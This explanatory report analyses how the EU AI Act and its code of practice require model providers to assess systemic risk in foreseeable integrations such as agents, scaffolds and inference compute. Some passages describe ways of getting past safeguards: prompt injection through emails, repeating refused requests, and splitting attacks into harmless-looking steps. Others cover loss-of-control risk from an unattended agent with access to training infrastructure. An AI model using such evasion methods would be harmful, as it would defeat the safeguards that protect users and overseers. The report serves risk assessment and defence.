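# Assessing systemic risk from AI models in the systems they will foreseeably be built into

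## Models, systems and the duty to look beyond the model

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models pose. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and other developers can build it into products such as a search tool, a coding assistant or a customer-service line. The danger depends on both the model and what those developers build around it. A company that tests only the bare model may miss risks that appear once someone connects it to tools, gives it more computing power or lets it act unsupervised. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, commit to considering the systems their models may be built into, as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

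### One model in two systems

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training, and the code that runs them. It takes in text or images and produces more text or images. On its own, it has no user interface, no filter on requests, and no way to act on its output. An AI system is the model together with the components that add these.

An office worker asks a model in a chat window for help with an unpaid invoice. The model drafts a reminder, and the worker reads it, corrects the amount and sends it from her own mail program. Now suppose her company builds the same model into an agent. Software called a scaffold gives the model a goal, then repeatedly carries out the step the model proposes, returns the result and prompts it for the next step. The scaffold also gives the model tools for running code and for reading and sending email. The worker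 types that all overdue invoices need chasing, and the model writes a script to search the accounts, finds three hundred customers and emails them all.

The model's parameters are the same in both cases. In the chat window, a wrong amount wastes a few seconds of the worker's time, but the agent sends it to three hundred customers before anyone has checked it. The agent also reads text from strangers, so anyone who knows the company's email address can send a message containing instructions meant for the model. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. The model may act on those instructions, using its access to the company's mailbox.

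People who assess models therefore distinguish what a model can do (its capabilities) from what its configuration or surroundings allow it to do (its affordances). The model could write that script in either setting, but it could run the script only in the agent.

### Who owes what under the AI Act

The Act has one set of rules for models and another for systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops a model or a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. It defines a "downstream provider" as the provider of a system that contains a model, whether that model is its own or another company's. A company that trains a model and sells a chat product built on it is therefore both the model provider and the downstream provider of the chat product.

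The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must give companies that intend to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal obligations. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

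Article 55 adds heavier duties for models that carry systemic risk. *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (Springlex, 2024) requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, "including their sources", whether they stem from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.

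Companies that build AI systems face rules that vary with the system's use. The European Commission describes this as a risk-based approach that applies to anything meeting the definition of an AI system. But Article 55 applies only to the model provider. The firm that built the invoice agent is responsible for its own product under the system rules. The Act leaves it to the model's developer to consider whether the underlying model makes it cheap for thousands of people to run fraudulent agents.

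A developer cannot avoid that question by keeping the model to itself and selling only a finished product. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), citing recital 97, says that a model generally counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and offers that system. The exception covers purely internal, inessential use that does not affect people's rights, but it never applies to a model with systemic risk. Responsibility also does not usually pass to a customer who adapts the model, since, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for model providers, those who modify or fine-tune a model do not automatically take on all of a provider's obligations.

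### What makes a risk systemic

The "systemic" in systemic risk has nothing to do with "AI system". Article 3(65) of the Act contains three conditions:

- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
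- It can spread at scale across the value chain, that is, from the model to the companies that build on it and on to their users.

An agent that mails out wrong invoices for one firm falls well short of meeting the three conditions. A model that enabled large numbers of criminals to break into company networks could meet them all. Signatories of the code must always examine four risks on that scale: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of populations or important decision-makers.

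The third condition already makes integration relevant, because the value chain consists largely of companies that put models into products. The European Commission goes further in its questions and answers on the Act, where it writes that some models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks through reach, scalability or scaffolding. This is in slight tension with the first condition, which ties systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities. The Commission reconciles the two by including other models with an equivalent impact. On that view, the software around a less advanced model can help turn it into a systemic concern.

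### Recital (b), clause by clause

Independent experts drafted the code of practice in three chapters. The relevant one is *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, called "the Code" below. The Code has ten recitals, which are statements of principle, followed by ten commitments that break down into detailed measures. Recital (b), "Principle of Contextual Risk Assessment and Mitigation", consists of two sentences.

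In the first sentence, Signatories recognise that the chapter is relevant only for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". A company that only builds an agent on someone else's model has no obligations under the Code, and a model provider does not have to certify each product its customers make.

Under the second sentence, however, assessment and mitigation of systemic risks should include three things outside the trained model: the architecture of the system around it, any other software that developers might build it into, and the computing power available for inference (running the model, as opposed to training it). The two sentences are compatible. A tyre maker does not design cars, but it still has to test its tyres at the speeds people drive. Similarly, the Code concerns the model's risk, and the model's surroundings matter because they help determine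 that risk.

The words "as reasonably foreseeable" limit the duty. A provider has to consider integrations it could have expected, for instance from its own plans or from how people already use similar models, but does not have to consider those that are merely conceivable.

System architecture means the components and how they feed into each other. In the invoice agent, it matters a good deal whether a filter checks only what the worker types or also the emails that the scaffold passes to the model. "Other software" covers the mail program, the accounts database and whatever else the model can reach. The recital's wording is "may be integrated", so the clause also covers integrations that do not exist yet. Inference compute determines how long the model can work on a problem, how many attempts it gets and how many copies can run at once.

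The stated reason is that these things matter to the model's effects, for example because they affect how well safety and security mitigations work. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse a certain harmful request, and it does so 99 times in 100 (an invented figure). Someone who asks once in a chat window will almost certainly be refused. A scaffold with enough computing power can submit the request a hundred times, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Real attempts are rarely independent, so the true figure could be quite different, but a refusal rate that is reassuring for a chat window can't be assumed to be reassuring for a scaffold without further testing.

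Safeguards can weaken for reasons other than computing power. An agent may split a job into steps that each look harmless, so the model never receives a request it would refuse. Many products also rely, without anyone having planned it, on a person reading the answer before acting on it, and this check is lost when an agent acts on the answer instead.

The system around a model can also lower the risk. An integrator might add its own filters, require a human to approve each message before it is sent, or let the model read only one folder. Recital (b) does not limit the assessment to integrations that increase risk, so a provider could cite such protections in its favour. The provider would then need grounds for expecting integrators to use them, and counting the protective integrations while overlooking the careless ones would not fit the recital's purpose.

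In the Code's glossary, "model" means more than the trained parameters. Samwald and colleagues also include different versions of the same model, such as versions with access to different tools or with different safeguards. A developer that offers its model with a built-in tool for running code is therefore offering a model version, and that tool falls within the assessment even without recital (b). For systemic risk purposes, "model" generally covers all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and the widely used versions. Recital (b) therefore matters mainly for components that other people add.

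### From the Act's recital 110 to a list of risk sources

The idea predates the Code. Recital 110 of the AI Act lists a model's level of autonomy and its access to tools among the influences on systemic risk. Both can change after training ends, because the same model has more autonomy and more tools in the invoice agent than in the chat window.

A second basis for the duty is Annex XI, which lists what the technical documentation required by Article 53 must contain. Under Section 2, point 3, providers of models with systemic risk must describe the system architecture where applicable. This is only a duty to document, so a company could in principle describe an architecture accurately without asking what risks it creates. The duty to assess those risks comes from Article 55, which refers to the sources of systemic risk, read together with recital 110.

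Measure 10.1 is the Code's counterpart to that documentation duty. Signatories keep a detailed description of how the model fits into AI systems and how the software components feed into each other, "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". This is a considerable qualification because a company that sells access to its model over the internet may know little about what its customers have built.

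Appendix 1.3 turns the general idea into a checklist of fourteen capabilities, ten propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways) and, in Appendix 1.3.3, thirteen affordances and other sources of systemic risk. A signatory has to consider both the model's ability to use tools, which is listed as a capability, and its access to them, which is listed as an affordance. The table applies five entries from Appendix 1.3.3 to the office example.

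| Source of risk in Appendix 1.3.3 | Chat window | Agent with code and email |
|---|---|---|
| Access to tools, computing power or physical systems | None; the output is text on a screen | Runs code, reads and sends email |
| Scalability | One reply at a time, at reading speed | Hundreds of messages, with several copies at work |
| Level of human oversight | The worker reads each answer before using it | The worker may see only the end result |
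| Interactions with other AI models or systems | Rare | May correspond with other companies' agents |
| Vulnerability of the environment | Mostly the worker's own judgement | The company's accounts and its customers' inboxes |

Other entries relate more to the developer's choices or the wider world. They include how the developer releases the model, how easily attackers could remove its guardrails or steal it, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. The entry on the number of users explicitly includes people who use the model through a system built around it.

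AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* counts the inclusion of affordances such as tool access among the Code's advances on existing company practice. That seems fair, though the appendix has limited force by itself. It is an open-ended list of potential risk sources that signatories use to identify risks, so a company may consider tool access and conclude that it adds little. But the company must explain its reasoning to the AI Office in a Model Report, where signatories justify their view that a model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must also explain there its assumptions about how others will use the model and build it into systems.

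### Legal weight and signatories

Article 55 is binding law, and the Code is one way of showing compliance with it. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary tool that the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed as adequate. Under *Article 55*(2), providers that follow neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

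The Act attaches a presumption of compliance to harmonised standards. Until such a standard is published, it allows providers to rely on codes of practice to demonstrate compliance, but Samwald and colleagues acknowledge in the Code's first objective that adherence is not conclusive evidence. Commentators sometimes overstate the legal effect of signing. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025), for example, says that adherence should bring a presumption of compliance. The Commission does promise signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

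Recital (b) has even less force, since it only guides the interpretation of voluntary commitments. But recital (i) commits signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and several measures turn the substance of recital (b) into requirements. Signatories must match their tests to the scaffolding and tools they expect people to use, so a signatory that tested only the bare model could hardly claim to have followed the Code. Signatories must also monitor the model inside any systems they offer, and update the Model Report when integrations change in ways that materially undermine their case for the model's safety.

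A company that has not signed the Code has more room to argue for a narrow reading of Article 55, but the argument would probably be weak. The article covers risks from the use of a model as well as its development, and models are nearly always used through a system.

In early September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole code of practice, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the relevant one here. The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies have models with systemic risk, because providers without such models may sign the chapter too, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the code. There is no deadline for joining. Meta, which announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, was not on the list, and neither were the Chinese developers DeepSeek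 and Alibaba. All three remain subject to Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that they place on the EU market.

The Code may matter beyond its signatories. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models, and thought it might indicate the norms that will shape expectations elsewhere. Companies that sign can still face scrutiny from the regulator. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about safety incidents.

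## Deciding which integrations are reasonably foreseeable

Providers have to consider only the integrations they can reasonably foresee, but the Code's glossary doesn't define "reasonably foreseeable", and Samwald and colleagues use the phrase in several measures without explaining it. The closest they come to a usable criterion is in Appendix 3.2, which covers elicitation, the technical work of bringing out a model's full capability before measuring it. The appendix is relevant because a provider has to decide which systems a model is likely to be built into before it can test the model under those conditions.

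### The two matching rules

Under Appendix 3.2, signatories must "at least" meet two conditions when they evaluate a model:

- The misuse rule: they match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario, meaning the people who would use the model to cause that harm.
- The expected-use rule: they match the setting in which people will probably use the model, for example by giving it equivalent scaffolding or tools.

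The expected-use rule covers integrations planned or considered for the model. It also covers integrations that people already use with similar models, if the signatory knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model.

"Considered" covers more than "planned". If a product team discussed connecting the model to hospital records and then dropped the idea, the company did consider it and should have a reason for leaving it out of the assessment. "Similar models" is also broad. In the Code's glossary, the term covers any general-purpose model that the signatory can assume, from the information available to it, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. Another company may have developed the model, so a popular agent built on a competitor's model counts.

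The words "cannot exclude" put the burden on the signatory, but Samwald and colleagues do not explain what would be enough to exclude a use. A technical barrier would probably be enough. For example, if an integration depends on live video and the model accepts only text, nobody can copy that integration directly. A ban in the terms of use is much weaker evidence, since the people most likely to cause serious harm are also likely to ignore it.

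The misuse rule depends on the risk scenario (an account of how a systemic risk might come about) and on who the attackers in it are. It contains no condition about what the signatory knows. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, write in *Position* that developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than look for the absolute limit of its capability.

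To apply the rule, a provider has to write down how much skill, money and time it assumes the attackers have. It could borrow the Code's profile of "non-state external threats", which are groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and extensive attack infrastructure. Samwald and colleagues wrote that definition to help protect models from theft and unauthorised access, but it would also suit a scenario in which organised criminals use a model to attack companies. Ten such people could build a sophisticated scaffold, so a test with a simple one would not match what they could do.

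### What the provider knew and what it should have known

A legal standard can depend on what a company actually knew or on what it should have known. The part of the expected-use rule that deals with similar models depends on actual knowledge. "Reasonably foreseeable", the phrase in recital (b), normally means what a sensible company in the same position would have anticipated. Two related EU laws use the same phrase, and neither makes the company's actual knowledge decisive.

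| Provision | Integrations or uses it covers | Whose knowledge matters |
|---|---|---|
| The Code, misuse rule | Whatever the relevant attackers could build | The attackers' abilities set the standard |
| The Code, expected-use rule | Those planned or considered, and those known for similar models | The provider's actual knowledge |
| AI Act, Article 3(13) | Unintended uses that predictable behaviour or other systems may cause | What the provider should have foreseen |
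| Product Liability Directive, Article 7(2) | Foreseeable use, and the effect of products likely to be used alongside | The public's legitimate expectations set the standard |

Article 3(13) of the AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as using an AI system outside its intended purpose in a way that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems", according to the European Commission's page on the Act's definitions. The other systems may include AI systems. So if two companies' purchasing agents could foreseeably push each other into absurd orders, the definition does not exclude this just because neither company intended it. The definition applies to systems, and the Code does not adopt it for models, but it is still a guide to what the shared term "reasonably foreseeable" ordinarily means in this field.

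The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers compensate people for harm from defective products, whether or not the manufacturer was at fault. In the adopted text (Council of the EU, 2024), "product" includes software, and developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Article 7(2) requires courts deciding whether a product is defective to consider, among other things, its reasonably foreseeable use and "the reasonably foreseeable effect on the product of other products" that people can be expected to use with it, including by interconnection. The preamble gives the example of a smart home, where one device can make another unsafe.

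Courts applying the directive look at the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, so a manufacturer cannot defend a product by showing that it knew of no danger. It can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, even with the most advanced knowledge accessible. This is stricter than asking what a sensible company should have known, and member states may remove the defence for some types of product.

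The directive is narrower than the Code on deliberate attacks, however. Its preamble limits reasonably foreseeable use to the intended use, ordinary use that fits the product's design, and use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". This includes some misuse, such as when a machine operator loses concentration, and a manufacturer stays fully liable if an outsider exploits a security flaw that made the product defective. But it does not include a criminal building a hacking tool around a product that isn't defective, which the Code's misuse rule covers.

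The directive states that a manufacturer does not consent to an integration merely by making it technically possible or by failing to prohibit it. That statement is about whether another company's component falls within the manufacturer's control. A model provider also cannot use it to show that an integration was unforeseeable, because a company can foresee an integration it does not control.

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December in the original text). Less than four months before the deadline, Baird (2026) counted three member states that had passed the necessary laws and twelve that had drafted them. The directive compensates only individuals, for death, injury, damage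 to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of private data, and it will not settle what the Code means. It may still affect how companies keep records, because a company that foresaw a dangerous combination for one law will find it hard to deny having foreseen it for the other.

### Making an inventory of integrations

Signatories to the Code must explain their assumptions about integration in the Model Report and be able to show the AI Office the key decisions in their assessment. The Code does not require them to keep a list of possible integrations, but a dated list, with a decision and a reason for each entry, is probably the simplest way to do both.

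A provider can identify foreseeable integrations more easily if it starts from the risk scenarios. For example, working out which integrations would help someone attack a power grid is a much smaller job than listing every use of the model, which no provider could finish.

The next step is to search the company's own records, including product plans, even shelved ones, and sales material. Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's promotional statements. If a sales presentation shows the model running a warehouse, the company can hardly claim later that it didn't foresee that use. Developer documentation shows which integrations the company has made easy. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can also see which tools customers connect, how long their sessions last and how many requests they send at once, often without reading the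 content.

Providers can also use outside sources. Measure 3.1 requires signatories to search for information relevant to each risk, and its suggested methods include web searches, literature reviews, market analyses, incident databases, forecasts and interviews with experts. Samwald and colleagues suggest monitoring software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media after a model's release. A provider can use the same sources before release to see what people are building with its earlier models or competitors' models.

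How far ahead to look is a matter of judgement, because the Code sets no period for an inventory of integrations. When signatories review their overall safety framework, however, they must consider how they expect people to use their models over the next 12 months, which seems a reasonable minimum for the inventory too. Under Recital (g), they should also extrapolate current adoption rates when identifying risks, so an integration that is rare but spreading quickly belongs in the inventory.

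The provider can then sort what it has found into five groups:

1. Its own products and its staff's use of the model. These always go in, because the company planned them.
2. Documented developer features. If customers can let the model run code for eight hours, the provider should assume that some of them will, whether or not it knows who.
3. Common third-party builds, such as popular scaffolds that already work with this model or a similar one.
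4. Hostile builds. Here the provider starts from the attackers' resources and works out what they could assemble, because waiting for an example would defeat the purpose.
5. Builds that nobody can yet describe. The provider cannot list these, so it records the limits of what it did consider, such as the longest run and the largest number of copies.

The limits recorded for the last group help signatories apply Measure 4.1, which requires them to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for changes in the risk's sources and the chance that tests missed some capability. For example, a provider that recorded its assumption that runs would last no more than eight hours can see when that assumption has become dangerous.

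Each entry should describe the tools, data and computing power the integration gives the model, the points at which a person approves an action, and whether strangers can write text that the model reads. It should also give the evidence and the relevant risk scenario. Listed integrations do not all need separate tests, because Recital (c) makes the depth of assessment proportionate to the risk, and one test can cover many products that differ only in branding or subject matter.

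### Internal use

A company's own staff are often a model's first users. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) defines internal deployment as a provider making a model or system available for use within the company. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo also finds signs that later models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were used internally before release. Staff may use a model for legal or personnel work, or for designing and training its successors.

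The Code's definition of "use" covers use by the signatory as well as by others. Signatories must also describe in the Model Report how they use the model to develop, oversee or evaluate models. An agent that works on a company's training code therefore counts as an integration too, and perhaps a more dangerous one, because it may have access that no customer would get.

It is less certain whether the AI Act itself covers a model that never leaves the company. Recital 97 suggests that it does, since its exemption for internal use does not extend to models with systemic risk, but Pistillo treats the broader question as open. Signatories can also wait until just before they place a model on the market to complete a full risk assessment, and by then their staff may have been using it for months. Measure 1.2 partly addresses this by requiring lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a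 model's life. A company can define those points by user access, computing power or affordances, so a cautious company would set one at the first internal rollout.

### An invented example: Brandt and its model B1

Suppose a company called Brandt has signed the Code and developed B1, a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Brandt keeps the parameters on its own servers and sells access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model and receive its answers. The API supports tool calling, in which a customer describes its tools to B1, B1 replies with the name of a tool and the inputs to give it, and the customer's software runs the tool. Each account can send up to 50 requests at once.

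Brandt also sells a coding agent built on B1. The agent reads a customer's program, edits files and runs commands. By default it asks permission before each command, but users can switch to an unattended mode that runs for up to eight hours. Brandt worries most about cyber offence, and its central scenario is a criminal group with the ten people and €1 million described above. Its staff have come up with five possible integrations.

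Brandt's own researchers want to run the coding agent overnight on the code that will train the next model. Brandt includes this integration and tests it separately from the version that customers use. The relevant risk is loss of control, which remains even if the researchers are trustworthy, because the agent would have access to Brandt's training computers and nobody would be watching it for most of the night.

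A retailer might build a customer-service assistant that reads emails and issues refunds. Brandt can easily foresee this integration, because tool calling makes it simple to build and many companies want one. Brandt lists it in the inventory but doesn't test it separately, because a run of mistaken refunds is far from a systemic risk, and a general test with tools and emails from strangers would cover this assistant and thousands like it. Brandt would have to reconsider if banks across Europe gave similar assistants the power to move large sums.

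The next candidate is a free scaffold that runs 20 copies of a competitor's model to search software for security flaws. Brandt's engineers have read about it, the competitor's model is about as capable as B1, and switching models means changing one line of settings. Brandt's limit of 50 requests wouldn't prevent this use, since the scaffold needs only 20. Because Brandt knows of the integration and can't rule out a similar use of B1, it runs the test. The scaffold could also make B1 better at finding flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite Big Sleep, a system in which Google DeepMind gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent based on a language model to find a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Outside groups have since built systems that support the same kind of search.

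A criminal group could write a scaffold that divides a break-in into harmless-looking requests and spreads them over many accounts. Brandt has no evidence that anyone has tried this with B1, but it includes the integration because the misuse rule depends on what the attackers in its scenario could do. The idea is plausible, since Goemans and colleagues cite a complex scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in autumn 2025. Brandt can have its own engineers build a stand-in with skill, time and money comparable to the criminals', so it doesn't need to guess their exact design.

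Finally, an intelligence agency could connect B1 to a secret collection of undisclosed software flaws. Brandt leaves this out for now because it has never planned or discussed such a product, it knows of no similar model used this way, and the criminals in its scenario could not get hold of the collection. Brandt could not reproduce the test either. This is its most debatable decision. Goemans and colleagues expect governments increasingly to combine models with assets that only governments hold, and point to a growing number of partnerships between developers and national security bodies. Brandt therefore notes that it will revisit the decision if it opens talks with an agency or learns of a comparable use. If its scenario had included hostile states, the misuse rule would probably have required it to estimate the effect from the start.

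### When anyone can download the model

Most of Brandt's reasoning depends on Brandt running B1 itself. If it published B1's parameters for download, the documented features would no longer be a useful guide to what people might build. Users could connect any tool, run as many copies as they could afford, and retrain the model to remove its refusals. The 50-request and eight-hour limits would no longer apply. Almost any integration known for a similar model would count under the expected-use rule, because Brandt would have almost no way to exclude it.

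The inventory would also have to cover a longer period. Measure 4.2 lists withdrawing or recalling a model among the responses to unacceptable risk, but Brandt could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. If someone published a much better scaffold two years later, it would work with those copies. A provider of a downloadable model therefore has good reason to look beyond 12 months and to leave a wider margin for builds that nobody can yet describe.

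A provider can't assume that a model's performance at release is the best it can do, because extra computing power can improve it later. Goemans and colleagues report that recursive self-aggregation, which spends more computing power on each answer, let Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small downloadable model, perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini on its high setting. The comparison doesn't show that small models can catch up on every dangerous task, and they say that inference can replace training only within limits.

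Brandt would also no longer see customers' sessions. It could make up for some of this loss with public sources, because people who adapt downloadable models often share the results in open repositories. Criminals and companies with private products usually don't, so the inventory would be weakest on the integrations of most concern.

Product liability would add little pressure on developers in some of these cases. The Product Liability Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer can be held liable for defects in the software under the Council of the EU's text, but the original developer cannot. The Code has no equivalent exception for signatories whose models carry systemic risk.

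### Are there too many uses to foresee?

One objection is that a general-purpose model has no natural limit to its uses, so a duty to foresee them is either impossible to meet or empty. Goemans and colleagues give this objection some support, writing that developers cannot predict all the ways people will use their models, and that a model's performance depends heavily on finding the best scaffold, which the developer may not manage before release. They expect the problem to grow as better models make more complex systems possible.

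But much of the reply is in the same paper, which argues that most AI systems built on frontier models do not meaningfully extend what those models can do, and that standard tools and prompting methods are now so common that they don't change the safety assessment. A provider can therefore look for the features that matter to a risk scenario instead of trying to predict products. If Brandt had 30,000 customers, it could not study each of their systems, but it might decide that four features matter most for its cyber scenario: running code, reaching outside networks, working for hours without approval, and running many copies. Each is either present or absent, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Testing with all four present will often show the most dangerous case, but adding tools can also confuse a model, so Brandt should test some simpler combinations too.

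This answers the objection for most ordinary products. It is a weaker answer for a scaffold that makes a model much more capable by a method nobody had thought of, which anyone can copy once it is public. No inventory made before release can rule out such a scaffold, so providers need a safety margin and have to keep monitoring after release.

### Does the rule reward not looking?

The other objection is that the words "known to the Signatory", read alone, give a company a reason to stay ignorant, since an integration it has never heard of does not count under that part of the expected-use rule. The word "considered" creates a similar incentive, since a cautious lawyer might advise staff not to put speculative product ideas in writing.

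Several other provisions limit the benefit of not looking for such information. Under Measure 3.1, signatories "will search for and gather" relevant information, so a company that avoided looking would fail to meet the measure even if it met the expected-use rule. The misuse rule has no knowledge condition. Appendix 3.2 sets only a minimum, and recital (i) requires a purposive reading, which deliberate ignorance would hardly fit. Article 55 of the AI Act does not limit the duty to assess systemic risks to those a provider knows about.

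These replies are convincing for public integrations. If a popular scaffold has thousands of users and many articles about it, a company's claim not to know of it would mainly show that the company had searched poorly. The replies are less convincing for the private systems that customers build through an API. The search duty covers information that is not tied to a specific model, and the search need only be as broad and deep as is "appropriate" to the risk. A company could search the web diligently but promise its customers never to analyse their sessions, and so learn nothing about the largest agent running on its own servers. Privacy may be a good reason for such a promise, which makes it hard to tell a responsible company from one that is deliberately avoiding the information.

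A provider can reduce the doubt by recording what it searched and when, including searches that found nothing, and which sources it chose not to use. It can also send its largest customers a short questionnaire about tools, unattended running time and human approval, which would fill many of the gaps without anyone reading a customer's data. Brandt, for example, might send one to every customer that regularly reaches the 50-request limit. Recital (e) recognises the importance of this kind of cooperation with companies that build on a model.

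## Testing capability in the expected architecture

Once a provider has an inventory of foreseeable integrations, it has to build some of them and measure what the model can do inside them. Goemans and colleagues call the improvements it may find there "non-model gains", because they do not come from training the base model. They sort these gains by source:

- Inference gain comes from spending more computing power when the model runs.
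- Systems gain comes from what developers add after standard training, such as tools, scaffolds, elaborate prompts and teams of agents.
- Asset gain comes from restricted resources that the model's developers and testers lack, such as classified data or specialised equipment.

Real systems often combine tools with extra inference compute. A cyber agent, for example, can outperform its base model because its tools help it detect flaws and because the extra compute lets it scan many databases and try many attacks.

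### How each component adds capability

Testers use capture-the-flag tasks to measure a model's skill at cyberattacks. In these tasks, the model has to find a flaw in a program and prove the flaw is real by extracting a hidden piece of text.

In a chat window, the model can only read the program and suggest where the flaw might be. If it has tools to run the program, it can test that suggestion. A failed test shows immediately that the suggestion was wrong, and often why, so the model's next one can be better. The model can therefore improve on its first attempt without any extra knowledge of security, because it no longer has to get everything right by reading alone.

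A scaffold makes long jobs possible by sending the model a record of earlier steps with each request, because the model retains nothing between requests. That record eventually outgrows the context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once. Some scaffolds then delete the oldest entries, while others replace them with a summary, a method called compaction. If a scaffold deletes the note that a certain attack failed, the model may well try it again.

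Developers measure inference compute in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A model can spend extra tokens on one long attempt, which gives it time to notice a mistake and change course, or on several separate attempts. Separate attempts can raise the chance of success, just as repeating a request can raise the chance that a model that usually refuses will comply. If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of success, 20 attempts give about a 64 percent chance of at least one success. An average score doesn't show whether repetition would help, because a model that solves 5 percent of 100 tasks might always solve the same five and never the other 95.

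For repeated attempts to help, someone must also be able to recognise which one worked. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is often easy in cybersecurity, since attackers can see whether they have got in. Attackers can test a copy of a program on their own computer as often as they like, but a login page that locks the account after a few failures doesn't allow hundreds of tries.

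Several agents can also work together. One might plan, another carry out the steps and a third check the results, or each might search a different part of a large program. A separate checker can catch an error that the agent that made it would have repeated, and dividing the work keeps each agent's record short. But agents can pass mistakes to each other, and every handover uses tokens.

Restricted data or equipment can give the model something it could not have worked out alone. For instance, a model given a collection of undisclosed software flaws could use them without having to search for them. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data sets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. They also say that the gains from restricted assets are very hard to estimate because few people have access to them. A provider can test with a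 substitute or ask a government to help, but results from one secret collection may not apply to another.

### Measuring the effect of inference compute

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in March 2026, provides some of the most detailed measurements for cyber offence. AISI allowed models up to 50 million tokens per attempt and found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the budgets that testers typically allow. The models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Even at the highest limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which an ordinary criminal group could easily afford.

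In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* expressed the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. At 80 percent reliability, the best current models' horizon on narrow cyber tasks rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit first prevents models from completing the longest ones. One of AISI's tests, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

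Computing power does not help this much in every field. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They raised the token limits, used compaction and let the models submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The table gives the average gain over the usual published budget, or over the highest one where published budgets vary.

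| Benchmark | Subject | Increase in token budget | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

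The small gains on the two software benchmarks partly reflect their high starting points. AISI reports that performance on software engineering tasks rose by about 25 percent between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench is the real exception, since a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. A provider therefore can't apply a curve from cyber tests to another domain such as biological risk.

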